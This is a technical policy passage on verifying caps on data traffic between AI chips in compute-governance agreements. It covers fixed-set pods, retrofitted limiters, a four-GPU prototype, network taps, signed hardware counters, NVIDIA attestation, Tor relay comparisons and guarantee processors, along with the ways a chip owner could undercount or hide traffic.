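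### Why an upper bound is harder

An owner can prove a lower bound on bandwidth by demonstrating one fast route, but proving an upper bound requires accounting for every route between the chips, including any the owner has not declared.

Unlike a Tor relay operator, who gains by looking fast, a chip owner under an interconnect limit gains by looking slow and can slow the links down during a test. Repeating the test or using better random data doesn't reveal this, because the chips do move the data at the lower rate.

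The table sorts some claims that an owner might make by the kind of bound that would support them.

| Claim | Bound needed | Where it has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| These chips form the declared cluster | Lower | Each declared link |
| The network reaches the speed in the contract | Lower | Shared links, with all chips sending at once |
| No other chips took part in this training run | Upper | Every link out of the cluster |
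| These two groups of chips cannot train together | Upper | All routes between the groups combined |

A timed challenge can support the first two claims, though the first also needs some proof of each chip's identity.

In principle, a verifier could fill a chip's ports with traffic from declared chips, so that a lower bound on that traffic also gives an upper bound on traffic from anywhere else. Suppose a GPU can receive at most 1.5 TB/s over NVLink. If a test shows 1.455 TB/s arriving from declared chips, no more than 45 GB/s can have arrived over NVLink from other sources during the test. But this 3% gap is 360 Gbit/s, which is 360,000 times the 1 Mbit/s that one proposal would allow. The bound also holds only during the test, because the ports are free again afterward.

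### The fixed set

Proposals for interconnect limits therefore try to control the connections themselves. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) introduced the "fixed set" in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND. The manufacturer configures a group of chips, or pod, to exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. Buyers could still use the pod for smaller jobs but would struggle to combine many pods into one large training cluster.

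The paper's original purpose was to find technical conditions under which the United States could exempt some chips from its export controls. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* also lists fixed sets and bandwidth bottlenecks as possible ways to enforce export restrictions.

O'Gara and colleagues describe how a fixed set might work. The manufacturer authorises each chip to connect only to the others in its pod. The chips then check for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any. Repairs complicate this because chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and someone must be able to replace them without opening the set to other chips.

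Their alternative is an adjustable cap on the number of partners each chip accepts, instead of a predefined pod. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks its partner's identity before exchanging data. A regulator can raise or lower the cap. This would suit owners whose permitted uses change, but the regulator would need a secure way to update chips already in use.

### Limits added to existing data centers

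Chips already in use could be limited through the network equipment around them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes arranging chips in pods of about 128 and fitting each pod's outside connection with a physical switch that has a slow and a fast setting. Inspectors, with the help of security cameras, would check that the equipment was in place and see which setting the switch was on. They would not need access to the owner's code, data or models.

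The proposal relies on pods having to send and receive much more data during training than during inference, which is the use of a finished model to answer requests. When several pods train one model together, each pod uses its own share of the data to calculate gradients, which are corrections to the model's parameters. The pods then combine their gradients before the next step. During inference, a pod only has to receive requests and send answers, usually as tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

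For Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, the gradients take up about 810 GB at two bytes each. A training step lasted about 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send and receive

810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s.

For inference, the proposal scales up a published result of 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 GPUs. A pod of 128 would process 40,000 tokens per second, and at 17 bits per token that is

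40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second,

or 85 KB/s. Ordinary training would therefore need about 1.5 million times as much outside bandwidth as inference.

Training methods that communicate less would narrow this gap, so the calculation allows for a 10,000-fold reduction in the bandwidth training needs, to 13.1 MB/s. Even then, a cap of 1 Mbit/s (125 KB/s) would make training about 100 times slower while leaving enough bandwidth for inference.

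The same 1 Mbit/s cap would make it impractical to load a model into the pod, since transferring the 810 GB would take about 75 days. At 400 Gbit/s it would take 16 seconds, so the proposal allows the fast setting occasionally, for example once every 48 hours.

The verifier could also test a physical limiter properly by attaching its own machines to both sides and sending data as fast as possible. Because the verifier would control both machines, neither would be deliberately slowed, and the highest rate they reached would be good evidence of the limiter's real cap at that setting. The verifier would then need the seals and cameras to confirm that nobody changed the limiter afterwards, and an inspection to confirm that the pod had no other connection.

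The equipment is easy to remove, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers both a strength and a weakness. Governments could relax the limits if large training runs became safe, but a government that wanted to leave the agreement could easily restore the fast connections.

### A working prototype on four GPUs

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, using two rented servers joined by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. Each server had two NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the proposal for retrofitted limits, supervised the project.

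A small program on each server counted the bytes the server sent and received. A database collected the counts every 15 seconds, and the researchers mostly looked at five-minute averages. They then ran several kinds of work and compared the traffic between the servers.

The researchers fine-tuned two existing language models, Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller Mixtral model, using all four GPUs. In one comparison, training produced about 1 GB/s of traffic between the servers, roughly 100,000 times the 10 kB/s or so produced by inference. The 1 GB/s is a rough figure, since they report 2 to 3 GB/s for training elsewhere in their results.

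They proposed a threshold of 1 MB/s, which could serve as a firm cap or as an alarm. A cap would allow only a thousandth of the traffic in the first comparison, and they concluded that the training runs could not then finish in a reasonable time. An alarm would flag traffic that stayed above the threshold. They also suggested an alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour, an average of about 0.56 MB/s. Loading a model set off the 1 MB/s alarm even when the later inference traffic was well below that rate, so the owner and verifier would need to agree on a procedure for loading.

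Images and video had been a concern because their files are much larger than text. Image generation came closest to the limit, peaking at about 700 KB/s with one request every two seconds. Video produced less traffic because each clip took so long to compute.

The result supports the basic assumption about traffic, but only on a very small system. The language model in the text-inference test fitted on one server, whereas companies often spread a large model over dozens of GPUs in several servers. A cap between those servers would interrupt ordinary inference, so a real limit would have to apply around the whole group. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also did not test other common uses of chips, such as research experiments or reinforcement learning, a training method that uses a lot of inference.

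The researchers call this software version "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the prover's own machines and the prover controls both the measurement and the report. A Tor relay's report of its own bandwidth has the same weakness, but Tor can use test downloads to check it for exaggeration. A similar test between two chips would not reveal traffic that the prover left out of the report.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that companies could begin by using the software voluntarily to build confidence. Installing it would take one engineer about two weeks, and the reports would reveal only the amount and timing of traffic. A company with something to hide could falsify the figures, so rival governments would have little reason to trust them.

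### Lucid Computing's pods

Lucid Computing proposes a looser cap and combines it with two other constraints. In its example, each pod is a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs with 13.5 TB of fast memory, enough to run a model with 6 trillion parameters. A traffic shaper, a device that limits the data rate, holds the pod's outside connection to an average of 1 Gbit/s in each direction over every minute.

The first constraint is memory. Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times as large would require at least 480 TB for the parameters and their associated working data. That would fill the fast memory of about 36 pods, so the pods would have to exchange data constantly through their capped connections.

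The second is a router that sends each incoming request to a randomly chosen pod. Users don't notice which pod answers, but a pod that needed to reach one particular partner among 100 would need 100 attempts on average, and each attempt would use up some of the cap.

Lucid Computing estimates that, with all these measures in place, training the larger model would take at least 350 times as many GPUs, or 350 times as long. The company produced this figure with an AI research tool based on Claude. If the cap were 10 Gbit/s instead of 1, the factor would fall to 35. Lucid Computing has not yet built the system or let anyone attack it, though it plans a trial. The company also makes no claim about models small enough to train inside one pod.

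Owners would have to give up some flexibility. A pod could only receive requests and return answers, so when a model needed to search the web or run a program, a system outside the pod would have to do it and send back the result.

### How low the cap has to be

Another proposal, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, derives a cap from Google's total output. It estimates that Google had chips equal to about 3 million H100s in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion text tokens a month. With 100 such chips in a rack, that is 30,000 racks, each processing about 6,200 tokens per second. The post puts the resulting input at 20 KB/s per rack, which matches this calculation at about three bytes per token. However, it misstates the token rate as 12 billion per second. It suggests a cap of 100 KB/s per rack.

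The proposals differ widely once the caps are divided by the number of chips behind them.

| Source | Cap in each direction | Chips behind the cap | Cap per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 125 KB/s | 128 | 1 KB/s |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | 100 KB/s | About 100 | 1 KB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB/s | 2 | 500 KB/s |
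| Lucid Computing | 125 MB/s | 72 | 1,700 KB/s |

Much of the difference between the caps comes from the work each is meant to allow. The two lowest caps assume the work is text. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's image test, traffic peaked at more than five times the 125 KB/s that the first proposal allows for an entire pod. Lucid Computing estimates that pods receiving many images take in 30 to 60 MB/s, and it sets its cap at least twice as high.

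Faster chips also require a higher cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a current GPU can process up to about 10,000 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, a large model. At two bytes per token, a 72-GPU rack would need 1.4 MB/s, more than their own threshold and 11 times the 125 KB/s cap.

Every increase in the cap weakens the limit in proportion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* implies that the cap would have to stay far below 13.1 MB/s to slow training much. Lucid Computing's design therefore has to depend more on memory and random routing than on the cap. An agreement would probably need different caps for text and images, and a procedure for revising them with each generation of chips.

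### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a link without interrupting it and leaves the network at full speed for permitted work. It supports the claim that two groups of chips did not train together. This is weaker than the claim that they cannot, which a limiter supports, but it may be enough for an agreement.

A tap on optical fibre can be a passive splitter, which sends the verifier's equipment the same signal the chip receives. The owner therefore cannot make the traffic look smaller than it is. This removes the main weakness of the software counter, but only if every relevant link has a tap, which Cankaya lists as a basic requirement.

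The cost of taps depends on where they go. Cankaya estimates that tapping all traffic between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price, because relatively little data crosses that boundary. Tapping the links between its chips would cost about 0.2 to 1.5%. A tap between racks misses any traffic that stays within a rack.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes using taps to confirm that traffic stays below its 100 KB/s cap. As a simpler step, it suggests replacing the cables between racks, which carry about 400 GB/s, with ones that carry about 100 MB/s.

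Other designs use taps to record what the chips are doing. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), taps are the default way to collect evidence. A separate, isolated system later examines random samples of the records, which keeps the equipment on the network simple.

The verifier may not need to watch every link all the time. In the LessWrong discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, one suggestion is to fit splitters widely but sample the links at random, so that the owner cannot predict which link the verifier will check or when. If the verifier samples a fraction *s* of all link-minutes, and forbidden traffic occupies *m* of them, the chance of missing all of it is about

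(1 − *s*)^*m*.

With 1% sampling, traffic on one link for five hours has a 5% chance of never being sampled, while for traffic on 100 links for an hour the chance is less than one in 10²⁶. Large training runs use many links for weeks, so light sampling could be enough if the verifier can recognise forbidden traffic in a sample.

Amodo Design tested whether ordinary hardware could keep up with a tapped 400 Gbit/s link. Its prototype hashes each packet to give the verifier a compact record of everything that crossed the link. At 400 Gbit/s, up to 595 million of the smallest packets can arrive every second, and a server with 32 processor cores could not hash them all. With packets of 1,500 bytes or more, which are more typical of large transfers, several hash functions kept up. A BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, reached only about 162 Gbit/s.

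The prototype would need roughly one server for every link, which would take up a lot of space in a large data center. Checking a speed limit is easier, since the equipment only has to count bytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design has also built a prototype that limits bandwidth directly. It uses network cards of this kind to cap each tray, a removable unit that holds some of a rack's chips. This would move the cap out of the main server's software, but the verifier would have to trust the card.

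Taps are least practical on the copper NVLink connections within a rack, where passive splitters don't work. Cankaya describes two alternatives, both of which would take at least a year to bring to manufacture. One adds a retimer to each cable and copies the signal from inside it, adding about 60 nanoseconds of delay per hop. The other changes the switch chip so that it copies a sample of the traffic to a monitoring port. This would add no delay and little circuitry, but only the company that makes the switch could do it.

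## Letting the chips measure themselves: signed counters and trusted hardware

Hardware in the chips' own ports could count the traffic on the NVLink connections that are hardest to tap. The prototype on four A100 GPUs also counted bytes, but its software ran on the prover's machines, so the prover could change the figures. A signed counter would count in hardware that the prover cannot alter and sign each result with a secret key fixed in the chip.

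A counter records how much data a link has carried, including during ordinary work, whereas a timed challenge measures how much the link can carry while the owner cooperates.

### How a signed count works

O'Gara and colleagues outline how a chip could sign a record of how much it has computed. A similar procedure for a link between chips A and B would have five steps.

1. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip and certifies the matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the chip can produce one.
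2. At start-up, the chip hashes its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The verifier compares the hash with those of approved versions.
3. The verifier sends each chip a fresh random number. The chip must include it in its report, so the owner cannot reuse an old report.
4. Each chip signs a report that contains this number, the identities of both chips, and the total bytes sent and received on each port.
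5. The verifier asks for a second report later, subtracts the first totals from the second, and checks that B received what A sent.

The verifier can time all this with its own clock. Suppose it sends the first request at time *t*₁ and receives the report at *t*₂, then sends the second request at *t*₃ and receives that report at *t*₄. If the count rose by *D* bytes between the two readings, then

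*D* ÷ (*t*₄ − *t*₁) ≤ average rate ≤ *D* ÷ (*t*₃ − *t*₂).

If the requests are 30 seconds apart, each reply takes 0.1 seconds and the count rises by 45 TB, the rate was between 1.495 and 1.505 TB/s. An owner who delays the reports only widens this range.

If the keys and counters are sound, the owner cannot invent a byte count, and one chip cannot answer for another. Each signed count covers what arrived at the signing chip's own port. Signatures alone would give the verifier less assurance in a timed challenge. The verifier would know that chip B signed the answer, but another chip could have worked it out and passed it to B.

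Several problems remain even when every signature is valid.

| Problem | What the verifier receives | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Idle link | A correct count close to zero | A test that fills the link |
| Unreported port | Correct counts for the other ports | An inspection, or counters on every port |
| Extracted key | Any count the owner chooses | Evidence of tampering, and a way to revoke keys |
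| Fault in approved firmware | A wrong count with a valid signature | An independent check of the counter |

Unreported ports and extracted keys matter most under an interconnect limit. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. In the earlier example of training Llama 3.1 405B, each pod had to send and receive about 131 GB/s. One Rubin GPU's network connection is faster than that, so a single hidden connection could carry that traffic. By contrast, an owner would have to compromise nearly every chip in a rack to exaggerate the whole rack's speed.

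### What NVIDIA's chips attest today

NVIDIA's GPUs already have signing keys for confidential computing, which lets customers process data on a cloud provider's machines without the provider being able to read it. Before sending any data, the customer asks for attestation, signed evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how this works on the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The chip derives the key that signs reports from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so changing that firmware also changes the key. Each report contains 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration settings. The customer's software compares these hashes with NVIDIA's reference values and checks with NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates. The hashes can confirm that a component is in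 an approved state, but they cannot convey a running byte count.

For servers with several GPUs, the evidence also covers the connections between them, though differently in each generation.

| | Hopper, "Protected PCIe" mode | Blackwell, multi-GPU mode |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group | Eight GPUs and four switches | Eight GPUs |
| NVLink traffic | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Evidence about the layout | Signed switch measurements and a check against the expected topology | Topology visible to the customer, but no proof of the switches' routing tables |
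| Signed throughput | None described | None described |

On Hopper systems, NVIDIA's software checks the GPUs, then the switches, then whether the devices are connected in the expected configuration. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* does not include link speed in its list of what a successful check confirms. When the switches are in a separate tray, a security component signs a hash of the switch firmware.

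Blackwell's encryption provides better evidence of which chips are at the ends of a link. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. A chip without the right keys could not read the traffic, even if someone wired it into the link. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* states that dedicated hardware encrypts at close to the link's full speed.

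Throughput is still hard to predict from the two ends of a link and its type. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested two Blackwell B300 GPUs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose contents the server's owner cannot read. They copied data between the GPUs at 510 GB/s, about 57% of the 900 GB/s that this generation of NVLink offers in each direction. They did not repeat the test without encryption, so the cause of the gap is unclear. When they disabled NVLink, the communication software fell back to a path that ran at about 10 MB/s. Ordinary test programs produced these figures, and the GPUs did not sign them.

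Adding signed counts would require NVIDIA to change how it uses confidential mode. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the full mode disables performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what a chip is doing. A separate developer mode leaves them on. A signed total every few minutes would probably reveal much less than these detailed counters. Attestation would also have to happen repeatedly, whereas NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes it as typically a one-time event at start-up.

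### Why cloud security is a weak fit for checking an owner

Confidential computing protects a customer from the server's owner, but on the B300 it still relies on the owner to run Fabric Manager, the program that sets up the switches. Yin and Wang found that customers cannot verify this program, its settings or the routing tables it creates. They suggest running Fabric Manager in a protected virtual machine and signing the routing tables.

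This gap is especially serious for a regulator because the server's owner is the party under inspection. Yin and Wang's server had 15 predefined groupings of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Activating a grouping took 10 to 20 seconds, so an owner could easily change the layout after an inspection.

The security model also doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues note that opening a chip to probe its connections is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That may deter a thief who wants the data on one particular GPU, but a government with a hundred thousand GPUs could sacrifice many of them while learning how to extract a key.

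Outsiders also have trouble checking the parts that NVIDIA keeps secret. Gu and colleagues read the H100's whole control-register space, about 4.2 million locations, from the host computer. In confidential mode, 1,042 locations still returned non-zero values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do. They also found that the host could reorder, repeat or drop some commands to the GPU, though it could not forge their encrypted contents. A signed counter would need protection against this, or an owner might be able to skip a reading or repeat a reset.

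The newest generation of chips may close some of these gaps. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin as a supported platform, but confidential computing support does not by itself provide a signed link counter.

### Protected hardware in Tor relays

Tor researchers have also tried to use hardware to make self-reports trustworthy. SGX-Tor, a 2018 design, runs the relay software inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. A relay could then report its own bandwidth without a scanner having to check it. This resembles the trusted router that Karame and colleagues wanted to place next to a prover, except that the trusted part is inside the prover's machine.

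SGX-Tor assumed that every relay would have this protection, which is unrealistic in a volunteer network. In *ParTEETor*, King, Hoak and colleagues (2024) asked how much a partial rollout would achieve. One protected relay per circuit is enough to stop some attacks. In a replay attack, for example, the entry relay duplicates a piece of data so that a colluding exit relay can recognise the resulting error. A protected entry relay would not duplicate the data.

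King and colleagues conclude that stopping bandwidth inflation requires protecting the entry, middle and exit relays, because any unprotected relay can exaggerate its own speed. They add that protecting the entry and exit would be enough if inflation mattered only as a step towards attacks that use those positions.

They simulated circuits using a list of 6,356 Tor relays from February 2023. If a fraction *p* of relays has protected hardware, distributed at random, the chance that all three relays in a circuit have it is about

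*p*³.

At 80% adoption, trusted hardware protects 51% of circuits. If fast relays are more likely to adopt it, 44% adoption protects more than half of all circuits, because clients choose fast relays more often. Clients could also insist on protected relays, but at 10% adoption this would cut the number of possible circuits from 33.6 billion to 33.6 million and make each user's choice easier to predict.

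Self-reports would still have two problems if the relay software were protected. An idle relay would report less bandwidth than it has. An operator could also inflate the report by sending traffic to the relay from another program on the same machine. The operating system that delivers the packets is outside the protected area, so the relay software would correctly record a speed that its internet connection cannot reach. A chip's counter can avoid the second problem if it sits in the port and authenticates the chip at the other end.

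### Guarantee processors and sealed enclosures

In *Part II* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a small guarantee processor that would monitor how the owner uses an accelerator and sign statements about whether that use followed agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect the processor and the accelerator from physical tampering. The processor's design would be public so that rival governments could inspect it. Those governments could also install three processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority result.

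In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component called an interlock. The interlock can count traffic without relying on the accelerator's own counters, and it can control which chips communicate. The owner declares the planned connections, and each guarantee processor asks an outside authority to approve them, possibly with a bandwidth or time limit. The processor then sends its encryption key only to the approved chips.

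Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating data takes about 75 operations per byte. For an H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink traffic, the share of the chip's computing capacity would be

75 × 900 × 10⁹ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%.

If the interlock is too slow to authenticate everything, it could authenticate random blocks, much as FlashFlow checks random cells.

An interlock is easiest to add to the network card, which owners can already replace. But NVLink traffic does not pass through that card, so the interlock would miss most communication within a rack. Counting that traffic would require hardware in the GPUs or NVLink switches. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, that would happen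 between 2030 and 2034.

For reports on past use, the enclosure only has to show that someone opened it, but to enforce a limit on future use, it would have to disable the chip before an attacker could remove the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though doing so to thousands of chips without being discovered would be harder.

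Repairs also complicate the choice of how large to make the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days, many from hardware faults. An enclosure around a whole rack is simpler to design than one around each chip, but someone would need to open it more often unless it held spare chips.

### What a timed challenge still adds

Even with trusted counters, a verifier needs to put traffic on an idle link to learn its capacity. But the counters make this test much easier. Because they record whether data crossed the link, the chips can generate the data themselves from a short seed, and the verifier no longer has to supply it from outside at NVLink's full speed.

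A challenge with fresh random data can also check the counters. Suppose a 30-second test over a 400 Gbit/s link proves that 1.5 TB reached chip B, but B's signed count rose by only 1 TB. Either the counter is faulty or 0.5 TB arrived through a port that B did not report. The check catches only undercounting, so a counter that adds bytes that never arrived would still pass. The check would also miss a hidden port that the owner leaves unused during the test.

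For older chips without signed counters, a challenge may be the only evidence of speed that a verifier can get without adding hardware to the link. If the verifier does not trust the chips' keys either, the challenge has to rely entirely on unpredictable data, a tight deadline and simultaneous tests. An inspector would also have to identify the chips physically, and the result would still be only a lower bound on speed.

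Current Blackwell servers may allow an intermediate option, in which the verifier trusts the chips' identities and protected software but has no link counters. The verifier's program could run in a confidential virtual machine on the owner's server. It would create a secret seed, generate data on chip A, send the data to chip B and sign the measured speed. Because the owner would never learn the seed, chip B could not generate the data locally.

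Yin and Wang's experiment shows that such a program can transfer data between GPUs at high speed. But the signed result would depend on the main processor's protection as well as the GPUs', and Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions of that protection. The owner would still control the switches through Fabric Manager, so the verifier would have better evidence of how fast the data moved than of which route it took.
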